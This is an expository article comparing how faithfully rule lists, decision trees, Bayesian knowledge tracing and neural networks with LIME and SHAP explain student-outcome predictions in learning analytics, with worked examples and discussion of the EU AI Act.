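# Do rule-based models explain their predictions more faithfully than neural models? Evidence from learning analytics

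## Predicting student outcomes and what makes an explanation faithful

Learning analytics collects and analyses data about students to improve teaching and learning. Much of it is prediction. A university may need to predict in week four who is likely to fail in week ten, and a tutoring program has to estimate whether a pupil can already add fractions before it selects the next exercise. Many of the models come from the neighbouring field of educational data mining, which *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining* (Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues, 2025) describes as the use of computational techniques to find patterns in educational data. Some of these models are short enough to read. A common view in the field is that a model made of readable rules explains its own predictions faithfully, whereas a neural network needs a separate method to explain it afterwards, with no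 guarantee that the explanation is right. Whether this view is correct depends a good deal on what "faithfully" means.

### Three prediction tasks

Predicting whether a student will pass a course or drop out is a pressing task in massive open online courses, where completion rates can be as low as 10%, as Swamy (2025) reports in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*. Swamy used clickstreams, which are logs in which every entry records a time, an action (pausing a video, submitting a quiz) and the video or quiz concerned. Swamy turned these logs into weekly features for each student and trained neural networks to predict pass or fail after 40% or 60% of the course, early enough for a teacher to intervene. The work covered 26 courses and more than 100,000 students. For many of these students, a simple statistical model could predict failure with a probability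 above 99% from the assignment grades of the first two weeks alone. Swamy excluded these easy cases and trained the networks on the remaining students.

A knowledge tracing model uses a student's earlier answers to estimate the probability that they will answer the next exercise correctly. After two wrong answers and two right ones on fraction problems, for example, it might estimate a 0.7 probability of a correct answer on the fifth. The tutoring program can use that estimate to choose between more practice and a new topic.

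Students who game the system get through exercises by guessing or using up the hints instead of learning. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, worked with a school year of logs from 59 students who used Cognitive Tutor Algebra, a program that sets multi-step problems and gives hints on demand. An expert had judged 708 of 10,397 short sequences of actions (6.8%) to be gaming. Predictions of gaming are therefore checked against a person's judgement, whereas predictions of dropout or of a student's next answer can be checked against later events.

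Accuracy is misleading when the proportions are this lopsided, since a detector that never reported gaming would be right 93% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer other measures. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen gaming sequence higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa is the agreement between model and labels beyond what chance would produce, divided by the largest such excess possible, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement. A detector that never reports gaming gets an AUC of 0.5 and a kappa of 0. Both measures compare predictions with outcomes or labels, so neither shows how well an explanation describes the model. An explanation can describe a bad model perfectly, and a model can do well on both measures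 even if nobody knows how it works.

### Four kinds of model

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one whose condition is met determines the prediction. For example, a school that records each student's quiz average, attendance, days since the last login, and gender in a course might use this list: if the quiz average is below 40%, flag the student; otherwise, if the last login was more than 14 days ago and attendance is under 50%, flag the student; otherwise, do not flag the student. People can write such rules by hand or have a program learn them from data. Experts' rules for detecting gaming are similar but also specify the order of a student's actions. Pinto and Paquette reproduce one that matches a student who clicks through to the last hint, then enters a wrong answer, then enters a similar answer that is also wrong.

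A decision tree arranges the tests as branches. The top test might be whether a student's quiz average is below 55%. The next test is attendance for students below that mark and last login for the others, and so on down to a leaf that holds the prediction. Each path through the tree is equivalent to an if-then rule, so the term "rule-based model" covers both rule lists and single trees.

A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or XGBoost, combines the outputs of many trees. If 310 of the 500 trees in a random forest predict that a student will fail, the forest's score is 0.62. Each tree can be read on its own, but no single path explains the score, because the score depends on 500 paths, one through each tree.

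A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. One unit might compute 0.8 times the number of missed quizzes minus 0.3 times the hours of video, replace the result by zero if it is negative, and feed it to the units of the next layer. Nothing about this arithmetic is secret. There are just thousands or millions of such weights, and no weight need correspond to anything a teacher would recognise. (Neural-symbolic models, which build explicit rules into a network's structure or training, are an attempt to have both.)

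### Where explanations come from

An explanation can come from the model's own rules, branches or weights. It can also be post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after training, often by studying only the model's inputs and outputs. Either kind can be local, explaining the prediction for one student, or global, explaining the model as a whole.

Rule-based and neural models differ less than they seem to in one respect, which is that both need explanations. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) point out that even a decision tree or a linear formula needs some explanation to connect its internals to the person who wants to know why it flagged a student. For a tree, that explanation may be no more than the path with the student's values filled in, but somebody still has to extract and present it, and somebody else has to read it.

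Post-hoc explanations take several forms. A feature attribution gives every feature a score, such as attendance +0.21, quiz average +0.09 and gender 0.00, where a positive score means the feature moved the prediction towards "will fail". LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods that produce these scores. A stand-in model is a small decision tree or formula trained to imitate the large model's outputs. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would reverse the prediction. For example, the model would not have flagged the student if attendance had been 75% instead of 55%.

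### Faithfulness, plausibility and the words around them

Suppose a model flags a pupil as likely to fail, and does so because he is a boy. The explanation on the teacher's screen gives low attendance as the reason. He has missed many lessons, and absent pupils often fail, so the teacher finds the explanation convincing.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what people expect or find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Later authors often take this distinction from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which drew it for language-processing software. The attendance explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination when a decision depends on the prediction, as when a judge relies on a program's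 forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

In the school, the teacher would probably talk to the boy about attendance and his attendance would improve, but the flag would stay and nobody would find out that the model sorts pupils by gender. A faithful explanation would have struck the teacher as absurd or offensive, and her reaction would have exposed the defect. Pinto and Paquette make the same point in their 2024 framework, where they argue that when an explanation is faithful but implausible, something is probably wrong with the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem in itself, because the aim of persuading users differs from the users' own aim of understanding.

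The case is invented but plausible. Hooshyar and colleagues predicted Estonian pupils' seventh-grade mathematics results from third-grade data. The methods that do not use explicit rules, including neural networks, based their predictions partly on gender. Hooshyar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which explanations left out a feature that the predictions depended on.

Fidelity is how often a stand-in model gives the same outputs as the model it explains. Many authors, including Swamy, use the word as a synonym for faithfulness, but it is better to keep the two separate because a stand-in can match a model's outputs without using the same information. For example, a model might use gender alone to flag all 50 boys in a group and none of the 50 girls. Attendance is below 70% for 45 of the boys and 5 of the girls. A stand-in that flags everyone below 70% agrees with the model on 45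 boys and 45 girls, so its fidelity is 90% even though it doesn't use gender at all.

Stability is how little an explanation changes under small changes to the input, the data sample or the random seed (the number that sets the randomness in training). Pinto and Paquette count it as a prerequisite for faithfulness. Instability does seem to be a warning sign, but requiring stability seems too strong. A tree that splits at 70% attendance treats pupils at 69% and 71% differently, so faithful explanations of the two predictions must differ. Stability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since an explainer that attributed every flag among those 50 boys to attendance would be perfectly stable and wrong each time.

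Intelligibility is how well the intended reader can understand an explanation. It varies with the reader, so a table of weights may help a researcher looking for a bug but be useless to a teacher during a lesson. Pinto and Paquette hold that an explanation must be plausible before it can be intelligible. The gender case is evidence against this claim, at least in its strict form. A teacher would immediately understand the explanation "flagged because he is a boy", and would object to it because they understood it.

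*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies for faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. A short rule list needs no proxy because its decision process can be read directly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a proxy that is easy to apply, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The attendance explanation fails this test, since a colleague who read it would expect the flag to disappear if the boy attended 95% of lessons, but the model would still flag him.

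Researchers disagree about whether studies with people can measure faithfulness. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) reserves user studies for plausibility. Pinto and Paquette recommend two kinds of user study for faithfulness: forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output, and counterfactual simulation, in which they look for a change that would alter it. These positions are mostly compatible, because what a study measures depends on what it asks participants to do. Asking which explanation they prefer measures plausibility, while asking them to predict the model's output tests the explanation against the model's behaviour.

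Even then, the choice of test cases matters a great deal. Attendance predicts the model's output for 90 of the hundred pupils above, and only the other ten, five boys who attend well and five girls who do not, show that the explanation is unfaithful. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) find that the values of their proposed measures also change with the distribution of the test data.

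### Two questions in one

The claim that rule-based models give faithful explanations conflates two questions, whether the explanation contains everything the model uses and whether a person can read it correctly. Dasgupta and colleagues make a similar distinction, asking that explanations both make sense to a user and reflect the model accurately. Pinto and Paquette argue that these two properties are independent and that a useful explanation needs a minimum of each.

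Pinto and Paquette (2025) describe completeness using explanatory potential, a notion from earlier work that refers to the extent to which a given set of facts about a model accounts for its predictions. A printed decision tree accounts for everything that happens between input and output, whereas a selection of a network's weights might account for 70% of it. But a printed tree with 400 leaves is close to unreadable, while a chart with three attribution bars takes seconds to read and may omit the feature that mattered. A comparison of rule-based and neural models can therefore give different results depending on whether the researcher is asking about completeness or readability.

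An explanation can be faithful to a model without being true of the student. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, which states that a faithful explanation need not supply the right argument for the task. For example, a decision tree might contain the rule that students with no login for 14 days will fail. Citing that rule faithfully explains the tree's prediction, even if the prediction is wrong because the student downloaded all the material and is studying offline.

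A faithful explanation of a model's prediction does not necessarily identify what causes the student's outcome. If illness keeps students from both logging in and passing, reminders to log in will increase logins without improving marks. Counterfactual explanations are easier than most to misread as causal, because "with attendance at 75%, this student would not be flagged" sounds like advice but only describes how the model's output would change. Hooshyar and colleagues make a related criticism of neural networks, which may treat self-efficacy (a student's belief in their own ability) as a predictor of gender when given data on both. A decision tree learned from the same data has the same weakness, although a reader is more likely to notice the odd rule.

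### The legal context

This matters most when a prediction affects someone's education. The European Union's AI Act classes certain educational uses as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, such systems may determine the course of a person's education and career, and therefore their ability to earn a living, and bad ones can perpetuate discrimination. Annex III of the Act, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces in its July 2026 wording, lists four uses: deciding on admission or assignment to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and monitoring for prohibited behaviour during tests. When a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone for the worse, Article 86 gives that person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of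 the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention faithfulness, but it is hard to see how an explanation that replaced gender with attendance could give the main elements of the decision.

Not all AI in education is high-risk, although Hooshyar and colleagues write as though it were. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify the evaluation of learning outcomes as high-risk only where it feeds into a final grade or a similar decision about a student's path. They exclude tools that support learning along the way, such as learning analytics platforms that track engagement and inform teachers. Under these guidelines, a dropout warning to a tutor would generally not be high-risk, but a model that placed the same student in a lower-level course would be. The Commission published the guidelines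 as a draft, with consultation open until 23 June 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

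## What a readable rule or tree guarantees

Rudin makes the strongest argument for rule-based models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful to what the model computes. For example, the school's three-line rule list tests only quiz average, last login and attendance, and those three lines fully determine which students it flags. Gender does not appear in them, so it plays no direct part in any prediction, and a parent can check this without knowing any statistics.

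A separate explanation of a complicated model cannot offer the same guarantee. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model can be unfaithful, because it can produce the same outputs from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to forecast reoffending. ProPublica journalists approximated it with a linear formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that it may depend only on features such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

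Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. A list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, and attendance and quiz averages fit that description better than raw clickstreams do. Rudin adds that even in computer vision, developers can build some forms of interpretability into a model without losing accuracy.

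All of this concerns the model as a whole, but a flagged student wants to know about one prediction. A statement about one prediction can be exactly true while leaving out nearly all of the model, for example "the model flags every student with a quiz average of 30%, whatever their other data". That statement could be true of a neural network too, although somebody would have to prove it. The argument that explanations must be wrong is therefore weaker for single predictions, because it assumes that an explanation replicates the entire model. Even in a readable model, though, the part that produced a prediction is not always a good statement of the reason for it.

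### One student and one path

Suppose a decision tree predicts whether students will pass based on whether they submitted the homework and whether they attended the lab. The tree checks homework first and predicts a pass for everyone who submitted it. For the rest, it checks lab attendance and predicts a pass for those who attended and a fail for those who did not. A student who skipped the homework but attended the lab follows the path "no homework, lab attended, pass". If the school prints this path as the explanation, she reads that she is likely to pass because she skipped her homework and went to the lab. But skipping her homework is not a reason for the prediction, because this tree predicts a pass for anyone who attended the lab, with or without homework.

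The notion of a sufficient reason makes this precise. Write κ(x) for the model's prediction for a student with feature values x, and let v be the student in question, with κ(v) = c. A set S of features is sufficient if every possible x that has the same values as v on the features in S also gets the prediction c:

for all x: if x_j = v_j for every j in S, then κ(x) = c.

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set from which nobody can remove a feature without losing the guarantee. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, calls it an abductive explanation. For the student above, {x2} is sufficient, because students with (0, 1) and (1, 1) both get a predicted pass. The set {x1} is not, because (0, 0) gets a fail. The tree's four possible cases look like this:

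| Homework | Lab | Prediction | Facts on the path | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | pass | homework | homework; or lab |
| yes | no | pass | homework | homework |
| no | yes | pass | no homework, lab | lab |
| no | no | fail | no homework, no lab | no homework and no lab together |

The path is too long in the third row and too short in the first, where it contains only one of the student's two independent reasons. He might wrongly conclude that he would have failed without the homework.

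Whether the path is unfaithful depends on what it means for a model to have "used" a fact. The tree did test homework, so the path is a correct record of the computation, which is what a programmer looking for a bug would want. But most readers assume the prediction depended on the listed facts, and it did not depend on the missing homework. Shapley values give a third answer, because the missing homework has a negative score. The path also depends on an arbitrary choice of which fact to test first. A tree that tested the lab first would make the same four predictions, but this student's path would then contain only the lab, and the path for the student in the second row would contain the superfluous fact. The sufficient reasons are the same for both trees.

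### How common redundant paths are

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if one could drop at least one of its features and the rest would still guarantee the prediction. They prove that some redundancy is unavoidable. Suppose students pass if they complete at least one of ten activities. If a student completed the first activity tested, the tree predicts a pass; otherwise it must test the other nine in the same way. The tree is therefore one long branch, and a student who completed only the last activity on it follows a path with ten facts, nine of them redundant. Every tree that gets all the cases right has this shape, so a better learning algorithm can't avoid the redundancy. Izza and colleagues also show that only a narrow class of functions can be represented by a tree with no redundant paths.

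To measure how often this happens, they trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI, which they limited to a depth of six, and ITI (Incremental Tree Induction). On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees were redundant. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible combinations of feature values. Redundancy varied widely between datasets. With Interpretable AI, 86% of the 22 paths in a tree for evaluating cars were redundant, but none of the 61 paths in a tree for recognising handwritten digits were. Redundancy can be much worse in deep trees. One path in an ITI tree for thyroid disease had a length of 40, although five or six features were enough to determine the prediction.

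Trees optimised for brevity had the same problem. In four such trees from earlier papers, each with only five to nine paths, 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every one had at least one redundant path.

None of the 30 datasets for which the paper prints full results concerns students, but student data are probably no exception, since courses often offer several ways to pass and such alternatives produce the long branch. Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That seems too strong for shallow trees. In the redundant paths of the Interpretable AI trees, typically a fifth to a third of the features were superfluous, so a path with six features would have one or two too many. It would still be readable,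 and the greater danger is that a student or teacher acts on the superfluous fact.

### Rule order and length

A rule from a rule list can be false when quoted alone, because "otherwise" limits it to students not covered by an earlier rule. The homework tree is equivalent to the list "if homework, pass; otherwise, if lab, pass; otherwise, fail". Its second rule, "if lab, pass", is true when quoted alone, because everyone who attended the lab gets a predicted pass. If the first rule were instead "if the student missed the final exam, fail", the second rule would be false when quoted alone, because a student who attended the lab but missed the exam would get a predicted fail.

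A rule in an ordered list applies only if no earlier rule does. An explanation can leave out earlier rules with the same prediction, because the outcome would have been the same if one of them had applied. But if an earlier rule makes a different prediction, the fact that it did not apply may be part of the reason for the outcome. A program that shows a teacher only the rule that applied may therefore leave out the decisive fact, even though nothing in the model is hidden.

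This gets worse quickly as lists grow. In a list of 20 rules with three conditions each, the last rule applies only if the other 19 have failed, and each of those can fail on any of its three conditions. A full account of the prediction may therefore have to refer to 57 earlier conditions as well as the rule's own three. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, and for that reason treats a model's sparsity as a useful measure of its interpretability. Exact explanation is also harder in theory for lists than for trees, even though a list may look simpler. A computer can find a sufficient reason for a tree's prediction in polynomial time, whereas Marques-Silva classes the same task for rule lists as computationally hard, though efficient in practice.

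Even a rule set or tree that is too long to read can be searched for a particular feature. Izza and colleagues trained a tree with 9,969 nodes, and a text search would show within a second whether it ever tests a given feature. If a tree never tests gender, gender plays no direct part in its predictions. If it does, someone still has to check whether the test ever changes an outcome. A neural network that receives gender as an input can't be searched this way, because it normally multiplies every input by some weight, whether or not the result affects the prediction.

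### Equally accurate rules with different features

Suppose 30 of 100 students fail a course. One rule flags the 30 students with attendance below 60%, and 25 of them fail. Another flags the 30 students who have not logged in for ten days, and 25 of them fail. Each rule classifies 90 students correctly. If 23 students meet both conditions, a school using the first rule will tell them they were flagged for low attendance, while a school using the second will tell them they were flagged for not logging in. Both explanations are perfectly faithful to the rule used. Which one a student hears may depend only on the random seed or the sample of students in the training data.

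The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where different models are about equally accurate, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. COMPAS and the three-rule list appear to be a real example, since they are equally accurate although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and the list uses two. Rudin presents the comparison as a reason to prefer the list, and it is a good one, but it also shows that accuracy does not determine which features a model uses. If simple models can usually match complicated ones, as Rudin argues, then different models with nearly equal accuracy are probably common.

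A faithful explanation of one model is therefore weak evidence about students. The Rashomon effect also applies to neural networks, but it may mislead people more when the model is a rule, because "if attendance is below 60%, the student will fail" reads like a finding about attendance. Checking whether all rule sets of similar accuracy use attendance would be more informative. The same caution applies to any single set of rules learned from school records, including those from the Estonian pupils.

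### Readable parameters in Bayesian knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing is not a rule list or a tree, but people value it for a similar reason, and it raises a similar problem. Khajah's *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* describes it as a popular interpretable model, in contrast to neural networks for the same task. It has four parameters for each skill, all with plain meanings: the probability k that a student knows the skill at the start, the probability t of learning it from one exercise, the probability g of guessing correctly without knowing it, and the probability s of slipping (answering wrongly despite knowing it). If L is the current probability that the student knows the skill, the probability of a correct answer is L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g.

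Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, compared three sets of parameters. The last column follows from the formula.

| Parameter set | Knows at start (k) | Learns (t) | Guess (g) | Slip (s) | Correct first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Guess | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Reading Tutor | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The three sets also predict almost the same proportion of correct answers at every later exercise. But under the first set, 56% of students already know the skill, and under the third, 1% do. Beck and Chang calculate that students would need 24 exercises to master the skill under the first set and 32 under the third. The difference matters because tutoring programs act on the estimate of knowledge. For example, the Reading Tutor, which listens to children read aloud, shows instruction when that estimate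 falls below a threshold.

The reason for the match is visible in the algebra. After n exercises, the average proportion of correct answers is

(1 − s) − (1 − s − g)(1 − k)(1 − t)^n.

The parameters k and g appear only in the product (1 − s − g)(1 − k), which is about 0.42 for all three sets, so a higher guessing rate can offset lower initial knowledge. Van de Sande, in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, found that this averaged form of the model is an exponential with three parameters, not four, and that this explains Beck and Chang's result.

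Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, argue that this is not an identifiability problem. A model is identifiable if different parameters always imply different distributions of the data, and they show that Bayesian knowledge tracing meets this standard under mild conditions. They seem to be right, because the three sets agree only on averages. Under the Knowledge set, nobody guesses correctly, so a correct first answer means that the student knows the skill, and the next answer will be correct with probability 0.95. Under the Reading Tutor set, a correct first answer was almost certainly a guess, and the next answer will be correct with probability only 0.58. The Knowledge set therefore predicts that 51% of students will answer correctly twice in a row, while the Reading Tutor set predicts 31%, so records of individual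 students could distinguish the two sets.

Doroudi and Brunskill instead attribute the problem to what they call semantic model degeneracy, in which the parameters that fit the data best can contradict the meanings that the model's designers gave them. They show that this can happen when students learn in a way that differs from the model's assumptions. For example, Beck and Chang fitted the model to records of 360 children using the Reading Tutor, treating each of 3,532 English words as a skill. A standard fit implied that children would need 22,313 encounters with the word "twist" to master it. When Beck and Chang steered the fit towards plausible values, the number fell to 15. The AUC on new data rose only from 0.614 to 0.620, so predictive accuracy was little help in detecting that the first set of parameters was absurd. The "guess" parameter is also misleadingly named in this program,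 because it partly measures how often the speech recogniser accepts a misread word.

Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro try to exclude such results in advance. In *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, they require that students who know a skill be at least as likely to answer correctly as those who do not, and that a wrong answer never raise the estimate of knowledge. These constraints rule out the Reading Tutor parameters above, under which a wrong first answer raises the estimate from 1% to about 10%. It is debatable whether that increase is absurd, because a child who knows almost nothing may well learn from a corrected mistake. The constraints narrow the choice of parameters, but they cannot show that the remaining ones describe real students.

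*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) found the same problem in a newer model, in which knowledge changes continuously over time. In the best fit on standard datasets, the parameter named "forgetting rate" measured how often answers occurred in each topic, and the field's usual validation methods did not detect this. Reporting that parameter's value would be faithful to the model, but a teacher who took it as a measure of forgetting would be wrong.

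### Computing the exact reason

Defenders of rules can fairly reply that a computer can repair redundant paths exactly. A simple procedure from Izza and colleagues tentatively frees one feature on the path, letting it take any value, and then checks whether the tree can now reach a leaf with a different prediction. If it can, the procedure restores the feature. Otherwise, it drops the feature for good and tries the next. For the student who skipped her homework, freeing homework leaves "fail" out of reach, so homework is dropped. Freeing the lab as well makes "fail" reachable, so the lab stays, leaving {x2} as the sufficient reason.

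The repair took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI, while training a tree with Interpretable AI took 70 seconds on average. The procedure finds a reason from which nothing can be removed, but not necessarily the shortest one, which is much harder to find in the worst case. It also treats every combination of feature values as possible, even ones that cannot occur, such as a student who has never logged in but has submitted four online quizzes. Izza and colleagues describe a version that accepts rules excluding such combinations, which can make the reasons shorter.

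Exact repair also corrects misleading quotations from a rule list. It does not resolve the Rashomon effect or degenerate parameters, which concern how the model relates to the students and would remain even if the model were explained perfectly.

The same check is seldom feasible for a large neural network. To prove that a set of features is sufficient, we have to show that no values of the other features would change the prediction. We can do this for a tree by checking its leaves, but in a network whose units replace negative values with zero, each unit can be either active or at zero, so 100 units allow up to 2^100 combinations. Automated reasoning programs can rule out most of these without examining each one, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

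In a review of progress in the field, Marques-Silva rated exact explanation of neural networks as ineffective in practice up to 2022, but credited it with "some practical scalability" by 2024. He lists exact explanation of random forests and boosted trees, such as XGBoost, as hard in theory but efficient in practice. These ratings count against the view that faithful explanation requires a readable model. Although nobody can read a forest of 500 trees as a single rule, a program can often produce a reason for one of its predictions that is as exact as a reason from a single tree.

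A newer approach, which Marques-Silva dates to 2025, works for any model, including a large network. It guarantees the explanation only for a sample of cases, such as the training data, instead of every possible input. Finding a sufficient reason then takes polynomial time, because the program only has to compare the student with the cases in the sample that received a different prediction. But the guarantee is weaker. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, which has seven cases and four features, the values x2 = 1 and x4 = 1 together count as a sufficient reason because no other case in the sample has both. A school that used this method on a network would know that the explanation held for every student in the sample, but a new student with the same two values could still get the opposite prediction.

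## How feature attributions are computed for tree ensembles and neural networks

Few tools in learning analytics report exact reasons of this kind. Most report feature attributions, which give each feature a score. To score a feature, a method compares the model's prediction with what the model would predict without that feature. A model that expects four inputs cannot run on three, so every method needs a substitute for the missing value, such as zero, the average, or another student's value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, concludes that no method is free of such assumptions and that two methods can disagree about a prediction without either being wrong.

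### LIME

LIME makes many altered copies of a student's record, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then fits a simple formula g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the altered copies z. Here f is the model, π(z) weights each copy by its closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

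LIME's scores depend on how far its altered copies of a student's record stray from the original. Suppose a tree predicts a pass for attendance of 70% or more and a fail otherwise, and a student's attendance is 60%. If the copies range from 55% to 65%, the tree predicts a fail for all of them and attendance gets a coefficient of zero. If they are spread evenly from 40% to 80% and weighted equally, the tree predicts a pass for a quarter of them, and the line LIME fits to the predictions rises by about 0.028 per percentage point. Each line is the best fit for its own range, but neither shows the 70% threshold, which is easy to read from the tree itself. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs for the same student can give different scores.

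### The Shapley value

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP methods treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Write v(S) for the average prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With d features, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature i becomes known. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change over all the orders in which someone could reveal the features.

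The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline v(∅), the average prediction when no feature values are known. Interchangeable features get equal scores. A feature that never changes v gets a score of zero. The scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game.

The homework and lab tree from earlier predicts a pass (1) if x1 = 1 (homework submitted) or x2 = 1 (lab attended). In this example, half of the students submit the homework and half attend the lab, and the two events are independent. The student who skipped the homework but attended the lab has the input (0, 1).

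| What is known | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/4 |
| x1 = 0 | 1/2 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

If x1 comes first in the order, it lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, a change of −1/4. If it comes second, the average is already 1 and doesn't change, so the score for x1 is the mean of −1/4 and 0, which is −1/8. For x2, the changes are +1/4 if it comes first and +1/2 if it comes second, so its score is +3/8. The scores add up to 1/4, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the baseline of 3/4.

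So the missing homework gets a score, even though lab attendance alone determines the prediction and is this student's only sufficient reason. The score of −1/8 is calculated correctly. It reflects the fact that half of the students known only to have skipped the homework are predicted to pass, compared with three quarters of all students. But a student who sees a negative score next to "homework" will probably conclude, wrongly, that submitting it would have improved her prediction.

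### KernelSHAP

With 13 features there are 8,192 possible sets S, and with 30 there are more than a billion. KernelSHAP turns the calculation into a regression similar to LIME's. Each set becomes a row of ones and zeros that records which features are known, and the method fits a weighted sum of these to the values v(S). A set with s of the d features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ],

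where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, each set of one or three features has a weight of 1/4 and each set of two has a weight of 1/8. The weight would be infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the method treats these as constraints: the formula must match the baseline exactly when nothing is known and the prediction exactly when everything is.

In the homework example, this leaves two sets of equal weight. Knowing only x1 moves the average by −1/4, and knowing only x2 moves it by +1/4. These add up to 0, but the constraint requires 1/4. The best fit adds 1/8 to each, which gives −1/8 for x1 and +3/8 for x2, as before.

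KernelSHAP's scores match the Shapley values when its regression includes every set of features. With many features, it samples only a small fraction of the sets, so the scores contain sampling error and can differ between runs. Another method estimates Shapley values by sampling random orders of the features. Its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many model runs.

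### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose a model uses only x1, predicting 1 when x1 = 1 and 0 otherwise, and x2 is an exact copy of x1, perhaps because two offices record the same attendance mark. Half of the students have x1 = 1. For a student with x1 = x2 = 1, the baseline is 1/2 and the prediction is 1, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two features.

One approach replaces absent features independently of the known ones. If only x2 is known, the program draws x1 from all students, so the average prediction stays at 1/2. Because x2, the copy, never changes the prediction, it scores 0 and x1 scores 1/2. The other approach conditions on the known features. If x2 = 1 is known, x1 must also be 1 because the two always agree, so the average prediction rises to 1. Whichever feature comes first now gets the full 1/2 and the other gets nothing, so averaging over both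 orders gives each a score of 1/4.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls these approaches interventional and observational, and argues that the choice between them depends on the purpose. Interventional scores are "true to the model" because a feature that the model ignores always gets zero, while observational scores are "true to the data" because they spread credit over features that carry the same information. The paper illustrates the difference with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under the observational approach because it correlates with the other features.

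They also compared the approaches on two practical tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's features with the average values, starting with the highest-scoring feature, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change that the test measured. The other task was to find which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. The observational ranking found more of the right genes, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest.

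If faithfulness means reflecting what the model used, the interventional approach is the better choice. Otherwise, a school that audits a model for gender bias could find a score for gender even though the model never receives it. That score might be a useful warning that other features act as a proxy for gender, but it would misrepresent the model's inputs. However, the interventional approach runs the model on combinations of values that cannot occur. The model does produce these outputs, but nobody trained or tested it on such combinations.

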